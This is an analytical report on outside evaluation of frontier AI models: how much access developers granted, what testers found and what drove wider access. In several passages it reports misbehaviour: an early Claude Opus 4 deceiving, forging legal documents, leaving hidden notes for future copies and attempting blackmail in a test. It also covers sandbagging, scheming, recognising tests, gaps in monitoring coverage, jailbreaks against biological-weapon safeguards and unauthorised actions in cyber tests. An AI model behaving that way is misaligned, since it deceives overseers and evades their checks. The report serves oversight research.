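Developers have rarely given outsiders access to a model's weights or its activations, the signals inside it as it works, because they fear theft. The main known exception is Goodfire's work on OpenAI's models. Researchers can use activations to build a probe, a small program that tries to recognise when the model is, for example, lying. A reliable probe could catch deception that never appears in the model's written reasoning.

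**Fine-tuning.** A model that refuses to discuss weapons may still contain knowledge about them that a little retraining can bring out. Fine-tuning therefore lets testers better estimate the worst a model could do. It also shows whether safeguards survive when customers adapt the model. Charnock and colleagues explain that the training examples used to break a model's safeguards could help criminals if they leaked. That risk is a weaker reason to withhold fine-tuning from testers when customers can already fine-tune the model, as they could GPT-4o through Microsoft's Azure. But a service that screens customers' data for harmful material does not give testers the unfiltered retraining they need.

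**Training data.** A high test score means little if the model saw the answers in training. Wan and colleagues found that no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with its tests. With access to the data, outsiders could check for overlap and try to trace bad behaviour to its source. Companies regard their methods of choosing and cleaning data as trade secrets. They may also have a legal motive, because a list of sources could help authors who sue over copyright, and Anthropic has already settled one such case for $1.5 billion. Stanford University (2025) reports that IBM was the only company in the index to give outsiders such as auditors access to its training data. IBM mainly serves businesses, though, and may have had less to lose by doing so than OpenAI would. OpenAI's embedded pilot gives Apollo relevant datasets, but only for the claims the two agreed to test.

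**Usage logs** record what people ask a model and what it does in reply. Researchers could use them to measure how often real users get dangerous help, or whether an agent that cheats in a test also cheats in real use. Logs would also have let UK AISI model ordinary use more realistically in its sabotage study. Privacy is a good reason to withhold customers' conversations, and METR's team at Anthropic cannot see customer data. It is a weaker reason to withhold logs of a company's own staff at work, where sabotage of safety research would appear. Apollo is due to examine some internal use at OpenAI. For customers, developers could publish anonymous counts of what people use a model for. The transparency index includes this as an indicator, but Wan and colleagues found that usage was among the subjects companies were most secretive about.

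Developers rarely gave outsiders access to **internal-only models**. Such access lets outsiders study risks that arise before a model is launched, or even if it never is. OpenAI's answer about GPT-5.5 shows that even "pre-deployment" testing may come too late to study those risks. Companies want to keep rivals from learning what they have built, but four of them managed that problem when they took part in METR's Frontier Risk Report. Transluce's pilot at OpenAI is another exception, though a partial one.

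**Free choice of whom to interview.** No developer has publicly promised to let an evaluator choose freely whom to interview. Companies fear leaks and rumours, as OpenAI's rules for Apollo showed. Documents show what a company decided, but an engineer can explain which warnings it overlooked or whether the team had time to run the tests properly. An evaluator who picks the interviewees can also compare several accounts of the same event.

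The exceptions are spread across companies and mostly date from 2026. No outsider is known to have had all six kinds of access at one developer. An evaluator without all six may find a strange behaviour in a model and have no way to learn where it came from or who knew about it.

### Does a rigorous audit need more than a black box?

Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 against relying on black-box audits. Their argument is strongest when the auditor wants to show that a model can't do something. An auditor with only black-box access can prove that a model can write a recipe for a toxin by getting it to produce one that works, but a thousand refusals don't prove that it can't, because a better prompt might have succeeded.

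Testers who can only send prompts could easily miss a hidden trigger. Suppose a model behaves badly only when a prompt contains three particular words in order, from a vocabulary of 50,000. There are 125 trillion such sequences, and a tester who tried a million a day would need more than 300,000 years to go through them, so a larger prompt budget would barely help. With access to the model's internals, the tester can use methods that don't depend on guessing the phrase, such as using gradients to find inputs that push the model towards the bad behaviour, though these methods can also fail.

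Tests on open models support this. Charnock, Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which altering a model's internals revealed harmful abilities that testing with prompts had missed. The EU's Code of Practice also supports this, giving activations and gradients as examples of what adequate access for outside evaluators may include.

The security objection to deep access is that each extra person who has it is another way for the model to leak. An evaluator could be hacked or dishonest. A company can repair a flaw in most software after a breach, but it cannot recover stolen model weights, and whoever has a copy can keep running the model without safeguards. If the model could help with cyberattacks or biological weapons, the theft would hurt the public as well as the company. A developer might reasonably decide that a somewhat better audit is not worth even a small chance of theft.

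This reply is persuasive against sending out copies of the weights, but less persuasive against letting outsiders study them on site or through a controlled interface while the developer logs every step. Some of the danger also comes with access that developers already grant, because a dishonest evaluator could use a helpful-only model for a cyberattack without seeing its internals.

Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that developers may lack staff who know how to set up such controls. Secure enclaves, which let two parties run a test without either seeing the other's secrets, also require everyone to be online at once. No trial of independent white-box testing on a closed frontier model has been published, so one side is extrapolating from open models and the other from security failures elsewhere.

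White-box access also leaves some questions unanswered. One expert on the Future of Life Institute's panel objected that a focus on a model's internals ignores the setting in which people use it. An auditor who wants to know how a company monitors its models still needs to see the logs and talk to the engineers.

How much access testers need depends on the claim they are testing. A week of prompting a model can support the claim that testers looked for known dangers and found none. Prompting alone could not establish the much stronger claims that OpenAI has asked Apollo to test.

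## What did developers do with what outsiders found?

However much access an evaluator gets, the developer decides what to do with the results. A company that invites testers in order to learn, rather than mainly to be seen inviting them, should change its models or plans when they find a problem. But any company would make some fixes because they are easy or protect its customers, so a response that required the developer to give something up is better evidence that it wanted to learn. It also matters whether the outsider checked the fix and whether the public could read about it.

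### Flaws in OpenAI's safeguards

In July 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer on its user's behalf. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the flaws could have let a skilled attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. CAISI at first thought the flaws were useless to attackers because of OpenAI's other protections. It then found a way past those protections, and the complete attack worked about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report.

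Almost any software company would have fixed the flaws too, since they endangered its customers and the repair took a day. OpenAI does not say whether CAISI tested the repair. The finding came too late to affect the launch. CAISI's early access helped it understand how the system worked, but it attacked the product only after the release.

UK AISI's work on the same product took much longer and required more from OpenAI. From May 2025, UK AISI tried to defeat the safeguards that keep ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological weapons. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes of the safeguards, helpful-only models and the chain of thought from the models that monitor conversations. OpenAI also switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. UK AISI looked for universal jailbreaks, which work on many different questions, and sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. In response,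 OpenAI changed its software, its enforcement or the training of its filters, and UK AISI then attacked the new version.

Because UK AISI attacked the safeguards repeatedly, an outsider checked OpenAI's fixes. According to OpenAI, UK AISI thought the safeguards had become substantially stronger. By the end, UK AISI could still find jailbreaks that got past the whole system, but developing one took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that OpenAI would probably have banned a real attacker before they finished.

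OpenAI met with UK AISI roughly weekly and built test versions for it, so this work took far more staff time than a one-day repair. The two products came out in July and August with safeguards that the institute had helped to improve, and OpenAI does not report a delay to either launch. OpenAI gave the public a summary but not the institute's reports, which is reasonable for jailbreaks that concern biological weapons.

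### Apollo's advice on an early Claude Opus 4

In 2025 Anthropic hired Apollo Research to test an early version of Claude Opus 4 for sabotage and deception. Apollo found the model engaged in strategic deception more than any other frontier model it had studied. Among other things, the model forged legal documents and left hidden notes for future copies of itself. Apollo did not think the model was capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and expected these attempts would have failed in practice. Apollo still advised Anthropic not to deploy this version "either internally or externally".

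Anthropic printed the advice and its reply in the model's system card. Its own staff had seen much the same behaviour. They thought the main cause was that the early version obeyed harmful standing instructions too readily, and most of Apollo's tests had told the model to pursue a goal "at any cost". While investigating, Anthropic discovered that it had accidentally left out the only fine-tuning dataset with harmful standing instructions. It made several changes to training, and reports that the released model very rarely obeyed such instructions.

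Anthropic published the system card without results from Apollo's tests on the final model, so Apollo had not confirmed the improvement. Anthropic concluded from similar scenarios of its own that the model now behaved roughly like others on the market. Apollo had already designed the tests, so repeating them would have been an obvious check, although it might have taken more time than Anthropic wanted to give it just before a launch.

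Apollo's advice concerned the early version of the model, so Anthropic did not overrule it by releasing a retrained one. But Anthropic's reply does not address the advice about internal use. It is also hard to tell how much difference Apollo made, since Anthropic already knew about the problem and might have fixed it anyway. The clearest point in Anthropic's favour is that it published advice that was bound to attract bad press. Axios' *Anthropic's new AI model shows ability to deceive and blackmail* (2025) reported the advice alongside the model's attempt to blackmail an engineer in a fictional scenario.

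### METR's reviews of Anthropic's risk reports

METR has reviewed several of the risk reports in which Anthropic argues how dangerous its models are. The first was a pilot report on Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 (METR, 2025). Two further reviews, in March and May 2026, concerned Claude Opus 4.6 and provide an unusually good record of what a developer changed.

The March review covered sabotage, meaning actions by the model itself that could contribute to a later catastrophe. Anthropic sent METR an unredacted draft on 11 February. METR replied with more than two dozen questions and, two weeks later, a draft of its criticisms. Anthropic revised the report within a week, and METR then dropped two significant objections and six minor ones. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) lists the dropped objections, including one that Anthropic had based a central argument on the dangers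 of reinforcement learning, although a model could also pick up bad goals at other stages of training. METR also published its review of the original draft, so readers can compare the two reviews.

Revising a report takes little effort, however, and METR had also asked Anthropic to change its practices. Anthropic was monitoring 10% of Claude Code use, and METR recommended monitoring closer to 100%. If Anthropic picked that 10% at random and a model misbehaved in five sessions, there would be a 59% chance that nobody checked any of the five. METR's review of the revised report still included this recommendation, along with the objection that the model might have recognised Anthropic's safety tests as tests.

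The May review covered the risk that AI could speed up dangerous progress by automating research. Anthropic had concluded, mainly from a survey of 16 employees, that Opus 4.6 could not yet do this. The crucial question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest answer available was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so the risk could still have been substantial even if all 16 had chosen it.

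At first, three employees thought it likely and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with all five and then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) reports that one of the five had never directly answered the question. METR dropped this objection from its updated review because it expected Anthropic to correct the text, though METR had not yet seen the correction.

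METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but METR (2026) wrote that it would probably have disagreed if it had seen only the evidence in Anthropic's original report. METR relied partly on its own tests and partly on the fact that the model had been on the market for months without credible reports of it automating a dangerous field of research. A review before the launch would not have had that evidence from the market, and METR might then have asked Anthropic for much more evidence. By the time METR's review came out in May, Anthropic had a newer model, Claude Mythos Preview, which neither the report nor the review covered.

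### The August report and faster research

Anthropic's next risk report, in August 2026, gave a higher estimate of the risk from misaligned models. The company attributed the increase to "recent incident disclosures related to model behavior in cybersecurity evaluations", according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. One of these incidents may have been the July accident at UK AISI, which traced the unauthorised actions to ten of 122 runs of a single cyber challenge. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported the label "very low", but it raised the estimate because it was less certain. If outside tests contributed to that decision, they changed the company's official view of its models, though not necessarily what it did with them.

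METR also reviewed the August report's section on automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But this time it disagreed with Anthropic on an important point, as it thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

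METR explained more of the concern in a second document, published the same day. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises its central estimate as being that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that most of the acceleration probably came from AI doing research. Ajeya Cotra of METR, who had read the document and Anthropic's policy, thought the company had already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

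Readers cannot check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic let METR share its main conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic allowed METR to disclose this, and the report includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss.

Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who leads much of its safety work, replied the same day in a post reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed with many of METR's conclusions and accepted that the redactions made them harder to check. He wrote that the redacted details were commercially sensitive and could give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. Both reasons apply to the same information, so readers cannot tell which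 mattered more. He promised that Anthropic would take new steps on safety and security and, within weeks, publish its own analysis, including where it stood in relation to its policy.

METR's warning had no visible effect on a release, and it came late for the July models. METR published it almost four months after the date it referred to, and Anthropic had launched Claude Opus 5.5 in the meantime. METR had tested that model before its release on 22 September. According to METR (2026), the evaluators had ten business days, twice as long as evaluators got with Claude Sonnet 4.5, to study whether AI was already dramatically accelerating Anthropic's research. They did not try to judge whether the model had crossed a threshold in Anthropic's policy. Mowshowitz notes that the system card put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more. Anthropic could edit METR's summary before it appeared in the system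 card, but METR approved the final wording.

By early December, Anthropic had had only a month to respond to the November warning. Adding security measures takes longer than revising a paragraph, so it would be premature to say the company disregarded the warning.

### OpenAI's claims about its releases

In its November 2025 post on external testing, OpenAI promised to explain how outside assessments had "shaped deployment decisions", but it gave no example of a finding that delayed, restricted or cancelled a release. It does not say how the launches of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 would have differed without the experts who tested them with biological scenarios. It says that evaluators who could read the chain of thought identified sandbagging and scheming, but not what it did about those cases.

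The best-supported example is OpenAI's revision of its worst-case tests for gpt-oss, its open-weight models, on outside advice. OpenAI recorded which recommendations it had adopted and gave reasons for rejecting the others. In October 2025, METR, one of the reviewers, published its own summary of its recommendations and OpenAI's follow-up. The review came at the right time, before OpenAI published the weights. The reviewers changed how OpenAI measured the danger, but there is no sign that they changed its decision to release the models.

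### The cases that reach the public

| Finding | Did the outsider check the fix? | Effect on the release | What the public could read |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI on ChatGPT agent, 2025 | Not stated | None, as the product was already out | OpenAI's account |
| UK AISI on ChatGPT agent and GPT-5, 2025 | Yes, by attacking each new version | Stronger safeguards; no delay reported | OpenAI's account |
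| Outside reviewers on gpt-oss, 2025 | Not stated | Better tests beforehand; no delay reported | Accounts by OpenAI and METR |
| Apollo on an early Claude Opus 4, 2025 | No | Anthropic changed the training; no delay reported | Apollo's summary, printed by Anthropic |
| METR on the Claude Opus 4.6 reports, 2026 | Yes in March; in May it relied on expected changes | None, as the model was already out | METR's reviews from before and after the revisions |
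| METR on faster research at Anthropic, 2026 | No fix yet | None visible | METR's conclusions, without most of the key evidence |

None of these findings is known to have delayed a launch. Perhaps none was serious enough. In each of its 2026 reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic that the overall risk was low. A delay could also go unnoticed, because developers often keep their planned launch dates secret. But a company that wants credit for listening to outsiders would have reason to publicize a delay caused by their warnings, and OpenAI's post, an obvious place to do so, didn't mention one.

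Findings that developers act on are also more likely to become public than findings they ignore. Suppose that evaluators give a developer 20 findings and it acts on ten. If eight of those ten become public, but only one of the ten it ignored does, outsiders see that it acted on eight of nine findings and conclude that it acts on almost everything. Approval rights, confidentiality agreements and self-interest all make such a gap likely. OpenAI, for example, had much more reason to describe a flaw that it repaired in a day than one that it left alone.

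METR's spring reviews are less vulnerable to this bias. Anthropic could have vetoed either of them, but it let METR say publicly that it was reviewing the reports while the work was still under way, so people would have known if Anthropic had then blocked a review.

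## Did wider access follow laws, incidents or rivals' moves?

Developers gave outsiders far more access in 2026 than in 2023. Most of the steps toward wider access came soon after a possible trigger, such as a new law, an incident or a rival's announcement.

| Date | Change in access | What came shortly before |
|---|---|---|
| By March 2023 | Wider: outsiders test early versions of GPT-4 | No law, pledge or known incident |
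| July 2023 | Wider: seven companies promise external red-teaming | Talks with the White House, while lawmakers considered new laws |
| November 2023 | Wider: developers accept government testing at Bletchley | President Biden's order on AI, 30 October |
| January 2024 | Wider: developers pledge credits to the NAIRR pilot | The same order |
| August 2024 | Wider: OpenAI and Anthropic sign with the US institute | The final votes on California's SB 1047 |
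| December 2024 | Wider: OpenAI invites safety researchers to apply for early access | None obvious; the governor had vetoed SB 1047 in September |
| April 2025 | Narrower: some testers of OpenAI's o3 reportedly get less than a week | Competition, including DeepSeek's R1 model in January |
| May to August 2025 | Wider: UK AISI repeatedly attacks OpenAI's safeguards; some GPT-5 testers read its chain of thought | The EU Code of Practice in July, after the British work had begun |
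| February 2026 | Wider: four companies join METR's pilot | SB 53 in force since January; no known incident |
| Spring 2026 | Narrower: the White House stops Anthropic from sharing Mythos with dozens more organisations | Alarm about the model's hacking ability |
| May 2026 | Wider: Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI sign with CAISI | The same alarm, and talk of compulsory vetting |
| July 2026 | Wider: OpenAI lets METR and Redwood investigate | The Hugging Face attack |
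| August 2026 | Wider: companies accept a federal review of up to 30 days | Trump's order of 2 June |
| August 2026 | Possibly narrower: OpenAI reviews how it grants requests for lowered safeguards | The accident during UK AISI's cyber tests |
| September 2026 | Wider: Anthropic and then OpenAI promise embedded evaluators | The summer's incidents; for OpenAI, Anthropic's promise |
| By 8 October 2026 | Narrower: OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers, including METR's main contact | Contract talks with evaluators, and an alleged leak |
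| 15 October 2026 | Wider: METR moves into Anthropic | The White House Accord; a share sale was weeks away |
| 16 November 2026 | Wider: OpenAI announces four embedded pilots | Anthropic's arrangement, the Accord and a California investigation |
| December 2026 | Possibly narrower: Apollo's head of research describes a tight limit on its pilot | None known |

In a busy period, chance alone would make outside pressure seem to explain almost everything, as it does in the right-hand column. At least ten events between July and November 2026 could be mistaken for triggers. If ten events fall at random in those 153 days, the 30 days before any given date will contain at least one of them about 89% of the time.

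Better evidence comes from checking whether negotiations began before the supposed trigger, and whether other companies under the same pressure also widened access. Cases where access widened when nobody was pressing for it are useful too.

### What the rules required

Some rules require a developer to let outsiders evaluate its models. Others require it only to disclose whether it did, so a company can comply by reporting that no outsider took part. American law has mostly taken the second approach. Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety test results to the federal government, but it did not require them to let outsiders test the models. Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

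California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is also about disclosure. A large developer must publish a framework that includes how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. When it releases a new frontier model, it must report how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing those risks, but it may lawfully report that they were not involved at all. The final version of New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, closely follows California's law.

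Illinois went further with SB 315, which requires annual audits from 2028, so a company can't comply by reporting that it had no audit. California also passed laws on AI auditing in 2026. A developer that expects compulsory audits has a reason to practise with evaluators it has chosen and to help shape the norms that later auditors will follow.

The strongest duties to permit evaluation are European, though they bind only companies that accept them. The EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them since August 2025, but it does not require them to use outside evaluators. Signatories to the Code of Practice, published in July 2025, promise to have qualified independent evaluators test a model in addition to testing it themselves. They can forgo the independent evaluation if the model is at least as safe as one that has already been through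 the process, or if they searched early for qualified evaluators and found none.

Signatories also promise to give some independent evaluators free access, after release, to the model's most capable version, its chain of thought and the version with the fewest safeguards. They promise not to retaliate against evaluators who test responsibly, which is part of what the 2024 letter on a safe harbour asked for.

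Whether a company signed the Code was a poor guide to whether it used outside testers. Most of the leading Western developers signed all of it. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains these promises, and Meta refused to sign at all. Yet Meta named eight outside testers for Muse Spark, while xAI named none for Grok 4.1. One of the exceptions may have covered Grok, though, and the European Commission could not fine companies until August 2026.

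### The White House Accord

Six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as voluntary. Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out its four layers:

1. The company monitors its models during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers.
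2. An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that somebody fixes the problems it finds.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from both the internal team and the outsider.

The third layer is a promise to permit some outside assessment, but it leaves nearly all the terms open. The Accord names no common auditor or testing method, and Reuters notes that the one-page text does not explain how to conduct the reviews. A company could arguably keep its promise by letting an auditor study its monitoring procedures without ever testing a model.

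The companies and the White House did not set dates until 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. They agreed that each company would hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and that its board committee would "aim to" review compliance by 31 January 2027. OpenAI had announced its embedded pilots more than two weeks before that agreement.

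### August 2024 and the fight over SB 1047

The US institute announced its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic on 29 August 2024, the day after California's Assembly passed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to hire an outside auditor every year from 2026. A cynical reading is that the companies offered voluntary federal testing to make a compulsory state audit look unnecessary. Altman's remark that testing should happen "at the national level" fits that reading well.

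The negotiations began before the final vote, however. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Promises to Provide US Government Early Access* (2024) reported on 1 August that OpenAI had already been working with the institute on an agreement. The bill may still have influenced the talks, since it had been before the legislature since February and the companies could anticipate it. The institute also had its own reason to seek agreements that year. The Biden administration had unveiled it the previous autumn, and it needed the developers' consent to test unreleased models.

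OpenAI came out against SB 1047 a week before the announcement. In the same week, Anthropic told Governor Gavin Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Anthropic also signed an agreement, which is hard to explain if the agreements were meant to defeat the bill.

Google and Meta also opposed the bill, which would have covered them too, but neither signed with the institute that summer. Google waited about 20 months, and Meta had still not agreed to federal review in June 2026. The threat of the bill therefore led only one opponent and one lukewarm supporter to sign that summer.

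Newsom vetoed SB 1047 a month later. Neither company withdrew from its agreement, though withdrawing would have looked very bad. More tellingly, OpenAI made a new offer in December 2024, inviting safety researchers to apply for early access to its next frontier models, according to its update on its voluntary commitments (OpenAI, 2025). The fight over the bill may have made OpenAI keener to sign, or to announce the deal when it did, but it is a poor explanation for both agreements.

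### May 2026 and the threat of vetting

The May agreements came amid much greater alarm over Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model so good at hacking that the company limited access to a small group of large technology and Wall Street firms. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Set to Sign AI Cybersecurity Directive as Soon as Thursday* reports that the White House rejected, on security grounds, Anthropic's plan to give several dozen more organisations access. The National Security Agency was already using the model, and the government was seeking more access for itself while restricting it for others.

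These moves became public over three days. On 4 May the New York Times reported that the administration was considering an order under which several agencies could test new models. On 5 May CAISI announced its agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. On 6 May Kevin Hassett, the president's economic adviser, said that models might have to be "proven safe, just like an FDA drug" before release, according to Bloomberg Government's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

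Hassett's comment came too late to cause the agreements. A newspaper report from the previous day is very unlikely to have caused them either, because three companies would need more than a day to negotiate access to unreleased models. But they may have known earlier what was coming. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) reports that White House officials had briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI the week before.

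Of those three companies, only Google was a new signatory, since Anthropic and OpenAI already had agreements. The briefing might explain why Google signed then, but it is a much weaker explanation for Microsoft and xAI, because the account does not mention a briefing for either. Microsoft also announced an agreement with UK AISI at the same time, which the White House had no power to demand.

Some of the work probably began before Mythos. NIST attributes the renegotiation of the older agreements to directives from the commerce secretary and to the administration's July 2025 AI Action Plan. *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* (Axios, 2026) cites a source who said that a separate plan, for the Pentagon to test AI used by government bodies, was also under way before Mythos was released. These facts don't establish when the talks with Google, Microsoft or xAI began,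 but they do show that officials wanted more testing before the scare gave them a stronger argument for it.

Meta's case again fits poorly with an explanation based on pressure. The company faced the same possible order in May but did not sign until officials had at least pressed it directly.

The threat also shrank after the companies signed. Trump pulled one version of the order because of concerns that it would hurt American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. The version he signed on 2 June encourages early access but does not require it (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). In *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order*, CSIS doubts that the order will change how developers deal with the government and sees it mainly as extending existing industry practice to more agencies. On that view, the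 rule followed the access, the opposite of what one would expect if law were driving the companies.

CSIS argues convincingly about the order's legal force but may understate its effect on a reluctant company. Officials could cite the order when they pressed Meta, and the order also led to the framework that companies accepted in August.

### From the July incidents to OpenAI's pilots

The July incidents led directly to one grant of access. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack on 21 July, and eight days later it agreed terms with the outside investigators who came to study it. The incidents are less directly linked to the September pledges and the embedded pilots.

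Anthropic was also embarrassed that summer, when its Mythos 5 model took most of the unauthorised actions in UK AISI's accident. But it had already been giving METR more access for some time. METR had reviewed several of its risk reports over the previous year, as Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) points out, and a METR researcher had worked inside the company in the spring. Amodei's pledge in September was a large extension of what Anthropic was already doing.

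Altman's pledge came on the same day as Amodei's. The incidents had been public for weeks and OpenAI had made no such promise, so a rival's announcement best explains the date. OpenAI had already shown interest in outside evaluation. In May it published a guide to designing third-party evaluations, which it said play "a critical role" in strengthening safety. But publishing advice on how to test a model commits a company to far less than offering employee-like access.

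The Accord does not seem to have softened either company's demands at first. Six days after signing it, both still sought strict editorial control. By 8 October, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had changed. Reuters published its story the following week, so public criticism of these demands came after the change. Anthropic may have known that reporters were asking questions, and METR and the other evaluators were presumably bargaining hard. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* quotes no reason from the company for the change.

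Anthropic was also about to sell shares to the public. Marketing began on 10 November, 26 days after METR's arrangement became public, and the shares had been trading for three days by 23 November (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO*). A respected evaluator on the premises could reassure investors who worried about accidents or lawsuits, but it could also publish something damaging around the time of the sale.

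METR came close to doing that on 5 November, five days before the marketing began, when it published its view that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed the company's early-warning threshold for faster AI research. A company that wanted METR's involvement only to help sell shares would have avoided that risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and some investors may have been pleased to hear that Anthropic's research was accelerating.

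The share sale also helps in judging the companies' worries about leaks. Dina relays a Reuters report that Anthropic asked some bank officers to bar core deal staff from working with rivals, including OpenAI, for six months after the listing. Most of the banks had to read documents on a platform that logged who opened each page. These rules resemble the exclusivity and supervision being discussed for evaluators. Anthropic was evidently guarded even with outsiders who posed no threat to its safety record, so its caution with evaluators did not necessarily come from fear of what they would find.

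### California's lawsuit and the November pilots

California sued OpenAI on 16 November, the day OpenAI announced its four embedded pilots. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses the company of developing dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misleading the public about its controls. The state wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the allegedly unlawful conduct, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over harm to ChatGPT's users, but those suits have little to do with evaluators.

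The lawsuit did not prompt the agreements that OpenAI announced. OpenAI had said on 9 October that it was finalising contracts with assessors, and Transluce had published the terms of its own pilot on 13 November. ITPro could give the opposite impression because it describes the suit first and writes that OpenAI "has since announced" the agreements. At most, the suit affected the timing of OpenAI's announcement, and even that is doubtful.

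The investigation behind the suit is a more plausible influence. Rob Bonta, the attorney general, opened it in September and subpoenaed OpenAI later that month, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. TheWrap's *California Sues OpenAI Over Alleged AI Cyberattacks, Safety Failures* reports that he also said that month that his office was examining Anthropic. Both companies therefore knew that officials were interested in their safety practices while they negotiated with evaluators. It is unclear whether Bonta opened the investigation before or after the pledges of 12 September.

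OpenAI's spokesperson defended the company against the lawsuit by citing the independent report on the Hugging Face attack, along with OpenAI's own technical report and new safeguards. The state alleges that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has engaged constructively, and no court has tested the claims. If the state is right, OpenAI was more open with investigators whose terms it could negotiate than with the state, which could compel answers. That would be unsurprising, since a company's answers to a prosecutor can be used against it in court.

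OpenAI connected the pilots to the Accord. ITPro treats this as an admission that political pressure forced OpenAI to act, but it quotes OpenAI as saying only that the assessments "also support" the company's commitments. Mowshowitz, by contrast, writes that "no one was forcing OpenAI to do anything". He is right that no law required the pilots. But by then OpenAI had made a public pledge, signed an accord with the president and watched its closest rival give METR access, so doing nothing would have hurt it.

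Google, Meta and SpaceX signed the same Accord, but none had announced an embedded evaluator by early December. They had until the end of the month to hire an auditor. Meta had also had an incident, which ITPro links to misconfigured tests by Irregular, the security company involved in incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic. So far, neither the Accord nor an incident had been enough to produce an embedded pilot. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI had also publicly promised one, while those of the other three companies had not.

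### Access that widened without a crisis

METR's pilot of February and March 2026 is the best example of access that was not prompted by a crisis. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI showed METR their most capable internal models five months before the Hugging Face attack, and before the alarm over Mythos. No government had asked them to.

SB 53, which had taken effect in January, may have had some influence. The law requires large developers to send the state a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, and METR's pilot was also about internal use. A company might have wanted METR's help in understanding a risk it now had to report. But it could have complied without showing METR anything, and the law does not explain why these four took part while others it covers apparently did not.

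Other examples are smaller. OpenAI says it has supported independent testing of early model versions since GPT-4, which predates the White House commitments of July 2023. Its embedded pilot with Apollo Research also grew out of earlier joint research. Apollo had already tested OpenAI's methods for training models not to scheme and studied how models behave when they suspect someone is watching them.

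The spring pilot also shows that the July incidents explain at most part of the improvement in publication terms. In that pilot, the four companies had already let METR publish a report that they could redact but not veto. In October, after the incidents, the pledges and the Accord, Anthropic still required SecureBio to get its approval before publishing.

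## Which incentives best explain the choices?

In October 2026 Anthropic gave up its veto over METR's reports but kept one over SecureBio's. Explaining both decisions requires at least two incentives, because a company that cared only about controlling what people read would have kept both vetoes, and one that cared only about outside scrutiny would have given both up.

Six incentives are worth testing: learning about risks; protecting secrets and controlling disclosure; building goodwill with governments; earning trust among the public, customers and investors; gaining recruits and useful research; and complying with the law. Learning and trust best explain why evaluators such as METR received access at all. Goodwill explains much of the access that government institutes received, and recruitment explains much about the fellowships. Legal compliance explains very little. Secrecy mostly explains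 the limits on access.

### Reasons to give access and reasons to limit it

Secrecy, staff time, launch dates and the danger of running a model without its safeguards are constraints that reduce the access a developer gives for some other reason. A developer that wanted only to protect its secrets would admit nobody, so secrecy can't be why Apollo Research has a team at OpenAI, though it may be why that team cannot read the company's internal messages.

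Charnock and colleagues weigh two benefits of wider access for developers against the risk of leaks and the demands on staff time. Tests become more rigorous, with fewer missed dangers and fewer false alarms, and governments, regulators and the public have more confidence in the results. The researchers suggest that the benefits of expanding access might outweigh the drawbacks, since companies often volunteer for assessments that no law requires.

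The access a company gives evaluators is limited evidence of its preferences. A company that gives an evaluator one week shows that it thought one week was worth the trouble. It could still sensibly refuse a second week, which may delay the launch and teach the company less than the first did.

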